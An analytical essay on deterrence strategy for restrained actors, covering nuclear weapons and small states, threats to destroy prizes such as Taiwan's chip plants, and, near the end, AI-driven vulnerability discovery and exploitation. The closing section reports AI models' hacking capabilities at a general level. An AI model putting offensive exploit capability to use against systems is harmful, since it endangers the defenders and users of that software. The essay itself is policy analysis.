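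| 0.8 | −2 | +4 |
| 0.5 | +10 | +25 |
| 0 | +30 | +60 |

Punishment stops working before denial does as an attacker cares less about its losses. Suppose each reduces the value of attacking by 50. All of punishment's effect comes from the losses it threatens, but 30 of denial's comes from lowering the chance of success, which matters even to an attacker that ignores its losses. The gap is wider if the attacker minds losing soldiers but not cities, as a dictator might. Threatening its cities then achieves nothing, while denial works as well as before.

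An attacker can also have a reason to fight that is unrelated to the prize. If it values conflict for itself by more than 10, it attacks in either case, even with full weight on losses. A leader who fears losing power does the same. If doing nothing is worth −20 to the leader, an attack worth −10 is the better choice. In *Deterring Regional Aggressors in the Post-Cold War Era*, Nichiporuk, Arquilla and colleagues (1995) saw this danger in regional aggressors. Strategists often add punishment to denial for such highly motivated attackers, according to a book review in per Concordiam. The added punishment helps only if the attacker cares about it.

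Locust-like actors are easier to deter because they want resources. A failed war uses up resources they could have spent on growth, so they have a reason to avoid one even though they have no interest in a bargain.

Denial is still useful when nothing can deter the attacker. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, distinguishes denial as coercion, which tries to change an opponent's mind, from denial as control, which limits what the opponent can do. Control doesn't depend on the opponent's values. In the example, an attacker that cares only about the prize takes the holding 60 percent of the time if the defender relied on punishment and 30 percent if it relied on denial.

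A 30 percent risk is tolerable once but not indefinitely. If the attacker came back five times at full strength, the defender would have only a 17 percent chance of surviving every attempt. The attacker's losses protect the defender, because even an attacker who doesn't mind losing ships has fewer left for the next attempt. Retaliation against shipyards can also leave the attacker with fewer ships, which is one reason Snyder thought no perfectly sharp line separates punishment from denial. The defender must destroy the attacker's forces faster than the attacker can replace them, and that gets harder as the attacker's economy grows.

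## Nuclear weapons and the security of small states

An actor that relies on conventional forces must spend more to stay safe as its rivals grow. Nuclear weapons seem to remove this need, because a warhead can destroy a city however small the country that launches it. Suppose an attacker is certain to win a prize worth 100 but values one of its own cities at 1,000. If the victim has one surviving warhead and the attacker thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that the victim will use it, the attacker should expect to lose more than it gains. The calculation is the same for an attacker with an army ten times larger.

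### Deterrence of the strong by the weak

French strategists built a national policy on this reasoning in the 1950s and 1960s and called it deterrence of the strong by the weak. General Pierre Gallois argued that a threat need only be in proportion to what an attacker stood to gain. France could never destroy the whole Soviet Union, but it could do more damage than conquering France was worth. Gallois also thought France needed its own nuclear weapons because he doubted that Americans would risk their cities to defend Paris.

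The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz extended the argument to other countries in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that leaders often misjudge how much damage a conventional war will do to them, but that nuclear weapons make the possible damage so obvious that even a careless leader notices. A small force is enough if the attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it, so its owner doesn't need to match a rival's arsenal or seize neighboring land as a buffer. If Waltz is right, nuclear weapons suit a restrained actor very well.

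Scott Sagan answered Waltz in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). Waltz had reasoned as if each state were one cautious person. Sagan replied that military organizations look after the weapons, and that these organizations have accidents and their officers may favor attacking a rival early or leave missiles where an enemy can easily hit them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off an alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm that sounded at a base in Wisconsin was the one for war, and pilots there were heading for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer stopped them.

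A small nuclear force makes false alarms more dangerous. A state that could lose all ten of its missiles within minutes has a reason to launch at the first alarm, while a state with missiles hidden at sea can wait to check whether the attack is real.

### Evidence from disputes and threats

One early statistical study estimated that two nuclear-armed states are 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) reanalyzed pairs of states with methods they considered more appropriate and found no significant reduction in wars. Both results rest on very few cases, because few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, and scholars usually count only one war between such a pair, the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan. With so little data, the estimated effect can be enormous or absent depending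 on the statistical method.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, but no more wars, between pairs of states in which only one had nuclear weapons. They thought states took on wider interests after acquiring the weapons. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalyzed the data and found that the emboldening effect depended heavily on including every possible pair of states and on pooling very different pairs in one regression.

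Nuclear-armed rivals may also fight indirectly. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) adds indirect conflicts to the usual data and finds them significantly more common between two nuclear-armed states. Strategists have long suspected that safety from a nuclear first strike makes smaller wars more likely, an idea called the stability-instability paradox. In the formal model from *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons. Goldsmith estimated how much three pairs of rivals (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States) would have fought without the newer arsenals, and found only limited support for the paradox.

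A restrained actor might also worry that a nuclear-armed neighbor could take its land by threat alone. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, examined more than 200 explicit threats meant to coerce another state. States with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than others, even when they had nuclear superiority. The book also covers 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, in which nuclear-armed states won concessions 35 percent of the time and other states 36 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's review, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. The threat cases exclude states that gave way before anyone threatened them, so the study may understate quiet intimidation. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear coercion at 30 percent, which is low but still gives a weak neighbor reason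 to worry.

Most of these studies treat all nuclear-armed states alike. Narang's *What Does it Take to Deter?* (2013) compares regional powers by how they plan to use their weapons. Under a catalytic posture, a state hints that it might turn to nuclear weapons so that a powerful patron will step in. Under assured retaliation, it threatens to use them only in response to a nuclear attack. Under asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use them first against a conventional invasion, as France did during the Cold War and Pakistan has done since 1998.

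Narang found that asymmetric escalation deterred conventional attacks, while the other two postures did little to deter them. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable he called the policy implications "disturbing", because other states might copy asymmetric escalation despite its higher risk of accidental use. The finding is awkward for a restrained actor, because assured retaliation best fits its scruples but would still leave it needing a conventional army to stop a conventional invasion.

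### Attacks on nuclear-armed states

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although they had good reason to think it had nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, a nuclear power, in 1982. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. In each case the attacker went after outlying or disputed land, and the defender fought back with conventional forces. Britain sent a fleet about 8,000 miles, and India retook the heights with infantry and artillery. Without those forces, each defender would have had to choose between a nuclear strike and losing the land.

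The fighting of May 2025 came closer to a nuclear-armed country's main population and military centers. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India blamed militants based in Pakistan, which denied involvement. On May 7 India fired missiles at nine sites, some of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Four days of air combat, drone attacks and missile strikes followed, and India hit several air bases, including one near the army's headquarters, before a ceasefire on May 10. India carried out these strikes despite Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons first, though that threat may have helped deter a ground invasion. That August Pakistan announced a new force of conventional missiles, which suggests that its leaders wanted an option short of nuclear weapons.

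Ukraine's incursion into Russia is the case hardest to reconcile with the claim that nuclear weapons keep core territory safe. In August 2024 the Ukrainian army crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but Russia used conventional forces to drive the Ukrainians back. Russia apparently did not think a small incursion that plainly could not reach Moscow was worth a nuclear war, even though it was on undisputed Russian soil.

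People often cite Ukraine as a warning against giving up nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

It is unclear how much protection Ukraine gave up, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons, and trying to do so would have given Russia a reason to attack and Western governments a reason to cut off aid. Russia's own arsenal did matter after 2022, since fear of nuclear war was one reason NATO governments refused to send troops. Nuclear weapons can therefore help an invader by deterring other countries from fighting for the state it attacks. Comparing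 the success rates of explicit threats does not capture this danger.

### Finding and hitting a small force

A small arsenal deters only if some of it can survive a first strike. Keir Lieber had been skeptical that technology decides the balance in conventional war, but in a 2017 article he and Daryl Press argued that it was making nuclear forces much easier to destroy. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of the article, estimates that better guidance raised an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened missile silo from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent in 2017.

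If each shot succeeds or fails independently, the effect depends heavily on how many silos the defender has.

| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Warheads fired at each silo | Chance of destroying all of 10 silos | Chance of destroying all of 200 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 90% | 13% |
| 90% | 3 | 99% | 82% |

An attacker with 20 warheads now has a 90 percent chance of destroying all 10 of a defender's silos. It needs 600 warheads to do nearly as well against 200 silos. A state's size matters again, because only a rich state can afford many silos. The defender can still launch before the attacking warheads land, but then it must rely on its warning systems to be right.

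A small state can hide its missiles instead. Lieber and Press think hiding is also getting harder because of better radar satellites, drones and data processing. They point out that for parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for doubting the survival of American submarines, but this offers little reassurance to a weaker state. Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to keep secure forces while countries with small arsenals struggle to do so. They also warn that cutting warheads leaves an attacker with fewer targets, so an actor that shows its restraint by keeping a tiny arsenal may invite an attack.

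### Whether AI could expose the survivors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warned that advanced AI might make the ocean "transparent", locate mobile launchers or enable a missile shield. Any of these could leave one state dominant over all others. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani replied in *Foreign Affairs* later that year that deterrence would probably survive, and they explained their reasons at length in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

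The case that nuclear deterrence can survive advances in AI rests on the fact that a first strike would have to destroy nearly every weapon. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines make little noise, and one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one would leave the attacker open to devastating retaliation. On land, the defender can string netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. The attacker could try to cut the links between leaders and their weapons, but British submarines carry sealed instructions for use if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system meant to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack beforehand, so a president whose AI system appeared to have found every Chinese weapon would still risk losing the country's cities if the system was wrong.

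Many of these defenses are cheap and need no advanced AI, which helps an actor that has fallen behind in technology. Edward Geist thinks AI may even improve deception more than detection, according to Perry World House's summary of his view in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. But Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly have Russia and China in mind. Britain and France each usually have only one missile submarine on patrol, so an attacker of either country would have only one to find at sea. The rest would be in or near port.

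Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that very fast AI progress could leave the defender vulnerable before it has adapted. If AI suddenly made better use of intelligence the attacker already collected, the defender might not know its launchers were exposed. It would have more warning if the attacker had to build something visible, such as a network of sensors across the oceans.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the opposing case, arguing that the cost of attacking retaliatory forces has protected them more than physical limits have, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country with a large lead could then afford radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and interceptors in orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived. More accurate missiles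 could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one of the strongest inhibitions against it.

Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. At the two launch companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale answers that many components are expensive mainly because of the design and testing behind them, citing a satellite sensor that sells for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That supports a large saving but doesn't establish a tenfold one for a whole fleet of satellites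 and drones.

A lagging state could add missiles, sabotage the leader's AI or seek a treaty, but Pimpale sees problems with each. The leader may be able to counter new missiles for less than they cost. Sabotage works only early on and could start a war. The leader also has little reason to sign a treaty that gives up its advantage.

### Missile defense and small arsenals

Pimpale supposes that a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If two rivals are equally rich, the one building interceptors runs out of money first. But a small state with 20 missiles cannot rely on this advantage against a superpower, which could easily afford the $200 million needed to intercept them all.

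Real interceptors in space are far more expensive. Golden Dome, the planned American shield, began with a 2025 executive order that called for protection against every kind of attacker. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), estimated that a system broadly meeting the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. About 60 percent of that would pay for interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that 7,800 interceptors could engage only 10 missiles at once, because nearly all of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Each would also need replacing after about five years.

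The orbital layer would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. Suppose North Korea can add a missile for $100 million. If the system grows in proportion, the United States must spend about 740 times as much to keep up. Even a tenfold fall in American costs would leave the ratio at 74 to 1. But the combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, as Winter-Levy mentions, so they might be able to afford even the higher ratio if they were determined enough. A cost advantage that would comfortably protect Russia or China can therefore be too small to protect a very poor state.

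In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who is in charge of Golden Dome, said the missile defense system would give priority to defending against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, relies on existing technology, and a second stage with newer weapons is due by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbital interceptors, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

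Funding is already a problem. In November a Republican-led Senate committee sharply cut a $17 billion request for Golden Dome in a draft bill (Lawrence 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

Even the narrower aim may be out of reach for now. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They add that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 long-range missiles with multiple warheads and sophisticated countermeasures. Over the next 15 years, the existing American ground-based system is not expected to reliably stop more than a few simpler missiles, even with planned improvements.

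A small nuclear state probably keeps its deterrent for some years, but it has to keep adapting its forces. The CBO expects that a missile shield could lead regional adversaries to build more missiles or better countermeasures. They could also look for other ways to deliver a weapon, such as using underwater drones or smuggling it in ahead of time. A state that wanted a few warheads to stay out of arms races may end up in one anyway.

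### What the weapons can protect

Nuclear weapons deter best when an attacker threatens something their owner would plausibly risk destruction to keep, above all its survival and core territory. They can protect even a weak state like North Korea, whose enemies have had vastly larger economies for decades and still can't make it give up what it cares about most.

Nuclear weapons do far less to protect a state's other interests than to deter invasion. Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952 and lost most of its empire over the next two decades. The Soviet Union had close to 30,000 warheads when it broke apart. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a lost export market or an ally that changes sides, because the war would harm it far more than the loss had.

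Unclaimed resources are even harder to protect with nuclear deterrence. A rival that builds on an empty asteroid takes nothing that anyone holds, and no single asteroid is worth losing a city over. An expansionist actor can therefore keep claiming asteroids indefinitely without giving its nuclear-armed neighbor a good enough reason to retaliate. It can also spend part of what it gains on sensors and interceptors that might one day make retaliation impossible.

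## Threatening to destroy what the attacker wants

A defender can also threaten to destroy what the attacker wants, so that a successful attacker gets only ruins. Unlike nuclear deterrence, this doesn't require weapons that can reach the attacker's cities, and the defender doesn't have to win the war. The threat may therefore appeal to an actor that is too weak to hold its territory and unwilling to kill foreign civilians.

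In the earlier calculation, punishment worked by adding q × D to the attacker's costs. Threatening the prize lowers V instead. If s is the chance that the defender destroys the prize before the attacker can secure it, attacking pays when

p × (1 − s) × V > C.

Take the same attacker as before, with a 60 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 at a cost of 20. If s is 0.8, the prize is worth 20 on average to an attacker that wins. The attack is then worth 0.6 × 20 − 20, or −8, compared with +40 if the prize is safe. The threat deters the attacker if it thinks destruction is more than two-thirds likely. At 50 percent, the attack is still worth +10.

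The threat also works better than the others against an attacker that cares little about its losses. An attacker that counts its losses at half their value gained 10 by attacking the well-defended holding in the earlier example and 25 by defying the threat of retaliation, but it gains only 2 here.

All this assumes that the defender can destroy everything the attacker wants. If half of the 100 is land that can't be destroyed, the attack is still worth +10 even when the attacker is certain that the defender will destroy the rest.

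### Mined tunnels and burning oil wells

Switzerland spent more than a century preparing to destroy its own roads and railways. It began placing explosives at strategic points in the 19th century, added many more during the Second World War, and started a systematic program in 1975, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to dismantle Cold War defences*. At the peak, about 2,000 bridges, tunnels, roads and airstrips held charges. The army hoped the charges would deter an invasion or at least slow it down. Hidden artillery covered the bridges to stop invaders from repairing them, according to 99% Invisible's *Self Sabotage*, which cites a book by the journalist John McPhee.

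Most of these charges were a form of denial, because a bridge is not a reason to invade a country. The Alpine rail tunnels were closer to a prize. Germany sent coal to Italy through them during the Second World War, so blowing them up would have destroyed one of the things that made Switzerland useful to it. Sweden similarly threatened to destroy its iron ore mines, a precedent that *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) cites. Germany invaded neither country, but it was already buying the ore and using the railways, so trade may explain this just as well as the threats do.

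Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait ignited or damaged more than 750 of its 943 oil wells as an American-led coalition drove them out in early 1991, according to the US Department of Defense. The wells lost roughly 4 to 6 million barrels a day. This did not stop the coalition, which was fighting to expel Iraq and could do that whether or not the wells were burning.

The damage was also easier to repair than people had feared. In March 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Fires* reported a forecast that the worst fires might burn for more than a year. Crews went from capping three wells a day in May to eight in October, and they capped the last one that November, according to the US Department of Defense's *Fighting the Oil Well Fires*. Putting out the fires cost Kuwait $1.5 billion, according to ADST's *Towering Infernos* (2016). Most of the oil was still underground, so a conqueror willing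 to wait a few years would have lost little of V. The threat works better when the target would take much longer to replace.

### The proposal for Taiwan's chip plants

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, in some of the most complicated factories ever built. McKinney and Harris proposed in a US Army journal that Taiwan should threaten to destroy these factories if China invades. They believed China could probably take the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst had told them China's military aimed to finish an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

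They wanted to make Taiwan "unwantable", an idea taken from a remark Mao Zedong made to Henry Kissinger in 1975. Taiwan would announce in advance that it would destroy its chip plants if China invaded, and might build a mechanism to do so automatically once an invasion was confirmed. The United States would prepare to evacuate the engineers. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, and destroying the plants would cut off its most important supplier in the middle of a war. The plan would therefore both reduce what China could gain by invading and punish it for doing so. It also includes sanctions, preparations for guerrilla war, and American assurances that the United States does not support formal independence for Taiwan.

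Critics doubt that chips matter enough to Beijing for the threat to work. China's wish to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be just as strong if the island were poor and agrarian, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. Cliff (2022), in a podcast also titled *Broken Nest*, called the value of unification to Beijing almost entirely symbolic. He also agreed with Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who wrote in a published reply that the loss of the chip industry would be minor compared with the other costs of a war. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year.

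If Taiwan is worth 100 to Beijing and the plants account for 10 of that, the certainty that they would be destroyed lowers the value of an attack only from 40 to 34. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, accepts that the effect is marginal but thinks it worth having. He points out that Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist, called in 2022 for seizing TSMC. Chen's statement shows that the plants tempt some people in China, but not that losing them would deter the leadership.

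A separate objection is that China couldn't run the plants anyway, because they depend on foreign machines, chemicals and software. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, see this dependence as the real deterrent. If TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, China would have a reason to seize it, as Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War. Foreign suppliers could make the plants worthless by refusing to deliver, so Taiwan would not have to destroy them. McKinney replies that Chinese engineers would eventually find ways around the missing parts, as they did with an older generation of chipmaking machines. If he is right, a supply cutoff would deter an attacker that wants chips soon but not one that can wait a decade.

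The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that destroying the plants early could also weaken Taiwan's defense, because its missiles need advanced chips. Waiting until the battle is lost would avoid this, but the invaders might reach the plants first.

### Whether the defender would go through with it

Once an invasion has begun, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would destroy Taiwan's most valuable industry. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that it would also cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous economic damage in any case. But a Taiwanese government facing defeat might prefer to keep the plants, since its people would need to earn a living under occupation.

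An attacker can encourage that preference by offering good terms. In August 2026 a Beijing-linked commentary account argued for guaranteeing TSMC's control over its own business after unification, according to 蕃新聞's *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026). If Taiwan's leaders believed such a guarantee, they would have less reason to destroy the plants, and Beijing would have less reason to fear this. Taiwan's government has also not adopted the threat. In October 2022 its security chief denied any plan to destroy the plants, Taiwan News reported.

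The threats in the other cases were easier to believe. Iraq gave up none of its own wealth by burning Kuwait's wells. A Swiss officer who blew up a bridge would have slowed the invaders at once, so he had a good military reason to do it even after deterrence had failed.

An ally may also be more willing than the owner to destroy what the attacker wants. In 1940 Britain attacked the fleet of France, its recently defeated ally, to keep the ships out of German hands, and killed nearly 1,300 French sailors. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, has compared destroying TSMC's plants to that attack. But an ally that talks this way can alienate the people it wants to protect. Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025) reports that when Elbridge Colby, then a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, spoke of destroying TSMC, a Chinese government spokesman said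 some Americans saw the company as meat on a chopping block. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that such talk could make Taiwanese people less willing to resist.

Automatic destruction carries the same risk of accidents as automatic retaliation. In 2001 two trucks collided in the Gotthard road tunnel and started a huge fire not far from a store of explosives. The Swiss army later said there had never been any danger of an explosion. The authorities still began removing the explosives within about a week, according to Swissinfo's *Army removes explosives from Gotthard tunnel depot*.

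Software may be safer than explosives. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, can reportedly shut them down remotely. McKinney thinks this would avoid accidental triggering, and that involving a foreign company and government makes the threat more credible. However, China could try to block the signal by cutting the 15 undersea cables that link Taiwan to the internet. A machine that has been switched off might also be easier to revive than one destroyed by a bomb.

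Even a very reliable trigger is dangerous if it has to stay armed for long. A device with a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm each year has a 63 percent chance of destroying the holding by mistake within a thousand years. To keep that risk to 1 percent over a million years, a society would need a device that misfires, on average, less than once in 100 million years.

### Attackers that don't want the prize

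A defender's threat to destroy what it holds works against an attacker that wants to use it, but does little against one that only wants the defender gone, because carrying out the threat would partly serve that attacker's goal.

The threat can even encourage an attack if the attacker wants to deprive a rival of what would be destroyed. American AI companies rely on chips from Taiwan that US export controls bar China from buying. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that if Chinese leaders feared falling irrevocably behind in AI, they might attack partly to cut off that supply, though they expect politics to remain the main consideration. Suppose depriving the United States of the chips is worth 50 to China, and Taiwan is 80 percent likely to destroy the plants as soon as an invasion starts. China can then expect to gain 40 from the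 destruction alone, twice the cost of the attack in the example, even if the invasion fails.

That incentive should shrink as production moves abroad. Goldstein (2026) writes in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that TSMC is spending $250 billion on 10 plants in the United States. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, and warned that China might want to act before then. The export controls also weaken the original threat because, as McKinney points out, the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy in peacetime, the less it loses if the plants are destroyed.

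### Using up a star system

A civilization could threaten to use up its star system's resources before an invader could take them. Computers can do more with each unit of energy at lower temperatures, so a patient civilization might want to save its fuel for trillions of years, until the universe is colder. If invaders approached, it could burn the fuel and do its computing immediately. It would get less computing out of the fuel this way, but would leave none for the invaders.

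A defender's threat to burn its fuel immediately is easier to believe than a threat to blow up a factory, because the defender gets something from burning the fuel. Suppose the fuel is worth 100 to the defender if saved and 10 if used immediately. The defender would rather burn it than surrender it for nothing, but would accept a credible offer to keep a fifth of it to save, since that is worth 20.

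Physics limits how quickly they could do this. The Sun has about 5 billion years of fuel left. A society with 10,000 years of warning could capture all of the Sun's light and still use only about one part in 500,000 of that fuel. To go faster, it would have to extract fuel from the Sun or fuse the hydrogen in the giant planets. On a rough calculation, fusing all of Jupiter's hydrogen would release as much energy as the Sun gives off in 75 million years. Doing that within 10,000 years would mean producing several thousand times the Sun's power and finding a way to get rid of the heat.

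The defender would also have to use up nearly everything. A locust-like attacker may only want enough matter and fuel to send probes to the next star. If that takes 1 percent of the system, the attacker can still get enough after the defender has burned 90 percent. A chain reaction such as vacuum decay would leave nothing, but it would destroy everyone else's holdings too.

The threat is particularly awkward for the reflecting society, which is holding its resources until it decides how to use them. A hostile rival could ruin that plan by faking an attack convincingly enough that the society burns its own fuel.

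### What the destruction would cost morally

Whether such a threat is worth making depends partly on how bad conquest would be. Suppose a holding is worth 100. Destroying it would lose all of that value, while conquest would lose 20 because most people there would go on living decent lives. If the defender is 80 percent likely to carry out its threat, the average loss from a successful attack rises from 20 to 84 (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20). The threat then does more good than harm only if it cuts the chance of attack to less than a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If conquest would lose 90, because the attacker would kill or enslave nearly everyone, reducing the chance of attack by about 8 percent is enough.

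These figures leave out the chance of recovery. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania regained their independence about 50 years after the Soviet Union annexed them, and Kuwait was free within seven months of Iraq's invasion. Irreversible destruction removes that chance. For a young star system, it could also remove nearly everything its people and their descendants might have become over billions of years, which is a much greater loss than losing what they have built so far.

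The calculation also counts people as part of the prize. TSMC's engineers could leave before anyone wrecked the plants, but the inhabitants of a star system might have nowhere to go, and burning all its fuel would leave them no way to live. Many might prefer conquest to death, and children could not have agreed to the policy. An actor with scruples about killing foreign civilians has at least as much reason not to kill its own. It could threaten to destroy only the fuel and industry its people don't need to survive, but an expansionist attacker could then take the rest.

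## Defending computers and networks when AI does the attacking

Radar stations, missile launchers and the remote switches on chipmaking machines run on software. An attacker that breaks into that software may be able to turn off a country's defenses without fighting its army. Oceans and mountains help a defender on land but don't block attacks over a network, so a restrained actor gains no distance from its enemies by staying within its own territory.

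### One flaw is enough

Some mistakes in software, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. An attacker may need only one usable vulnerability, so the defender has to worry about all of them.

The defender has advantages too. It can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees the code. Fixes are easy to copy, so one fix can protect a million machines, though the flaw exposes all of them until the fix arrives. The defender can also watch the network an intruder has to move through. If an attack takes five steps and the defender has a 20 percent chance of noticing each one, the attacker gets through unseen only about a third of the time.

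Suppose a system has N serious vulnerabilities. The defender leaves a fraction r of them unfixed, and the attacker has a probability a of finding each one that remains. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is

1 − (1 − a)^(r × N).

Suppose a system has 100 vulnerabilities and the attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of finding each one. If the defender fixes half of them, the attacker is almost certain to find a way in. Fixing 90 leaves the attacker a 65 percent chance, and fixing 99 leaves 10 percent. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the last ten repairs, which helps explain why Garfinkel and Dafoe expected very thorough searching to favor the defender.

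The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, which is wrong if both use the same AI model. A defender that searches first will then have fixed most of the flaws the attacker's copy can find, so it is safer than the formula implies. An attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model could not.

### What Mythos Preview could do

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Through this program, called Project Glasswing, Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits to search for vulnerabilities (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an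 operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence and treats finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimates that Mythos is about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months.

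The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. At 21 notable organizations, the number of severe vulnerabilities on record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But the partners had far more money to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. A startup reported that some small, freely available models could recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

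The clearest improvement was therefore in writing exploits, a skill that attackers need and defenders could mostly do without. Defenders still get some use from it, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves their staff from investigating false alarms.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. By May the model had become the first to complete both of the institute's simulated networks, one of them in three of ten attempts. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute's initial tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which is what a careful defender most needs to know.

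### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

In a May update, Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 severe vulnerabilities, and that the main constraint had become fixing flaws rather than finding them. In its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, repairs lagged behind discoveries.

| Severe vulnerabilities in open-source software, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
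| Model's estimate of how many it had found | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 bugs include some that Anthropic passed on without checking because maintainers asked for them. Only 14 percent of the 530 had a fix, partly because most of the usual 90 days before disclosure remained, and some fixes may not have been counted. But several maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down. Severe bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and if that average covers only patched bugs, it leaves out the ones that take longest to fix.

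Companies fixed their own code faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. So the delay in open-source software seems to come more from a shortage of people to check and fix code than from weakness in the AI.

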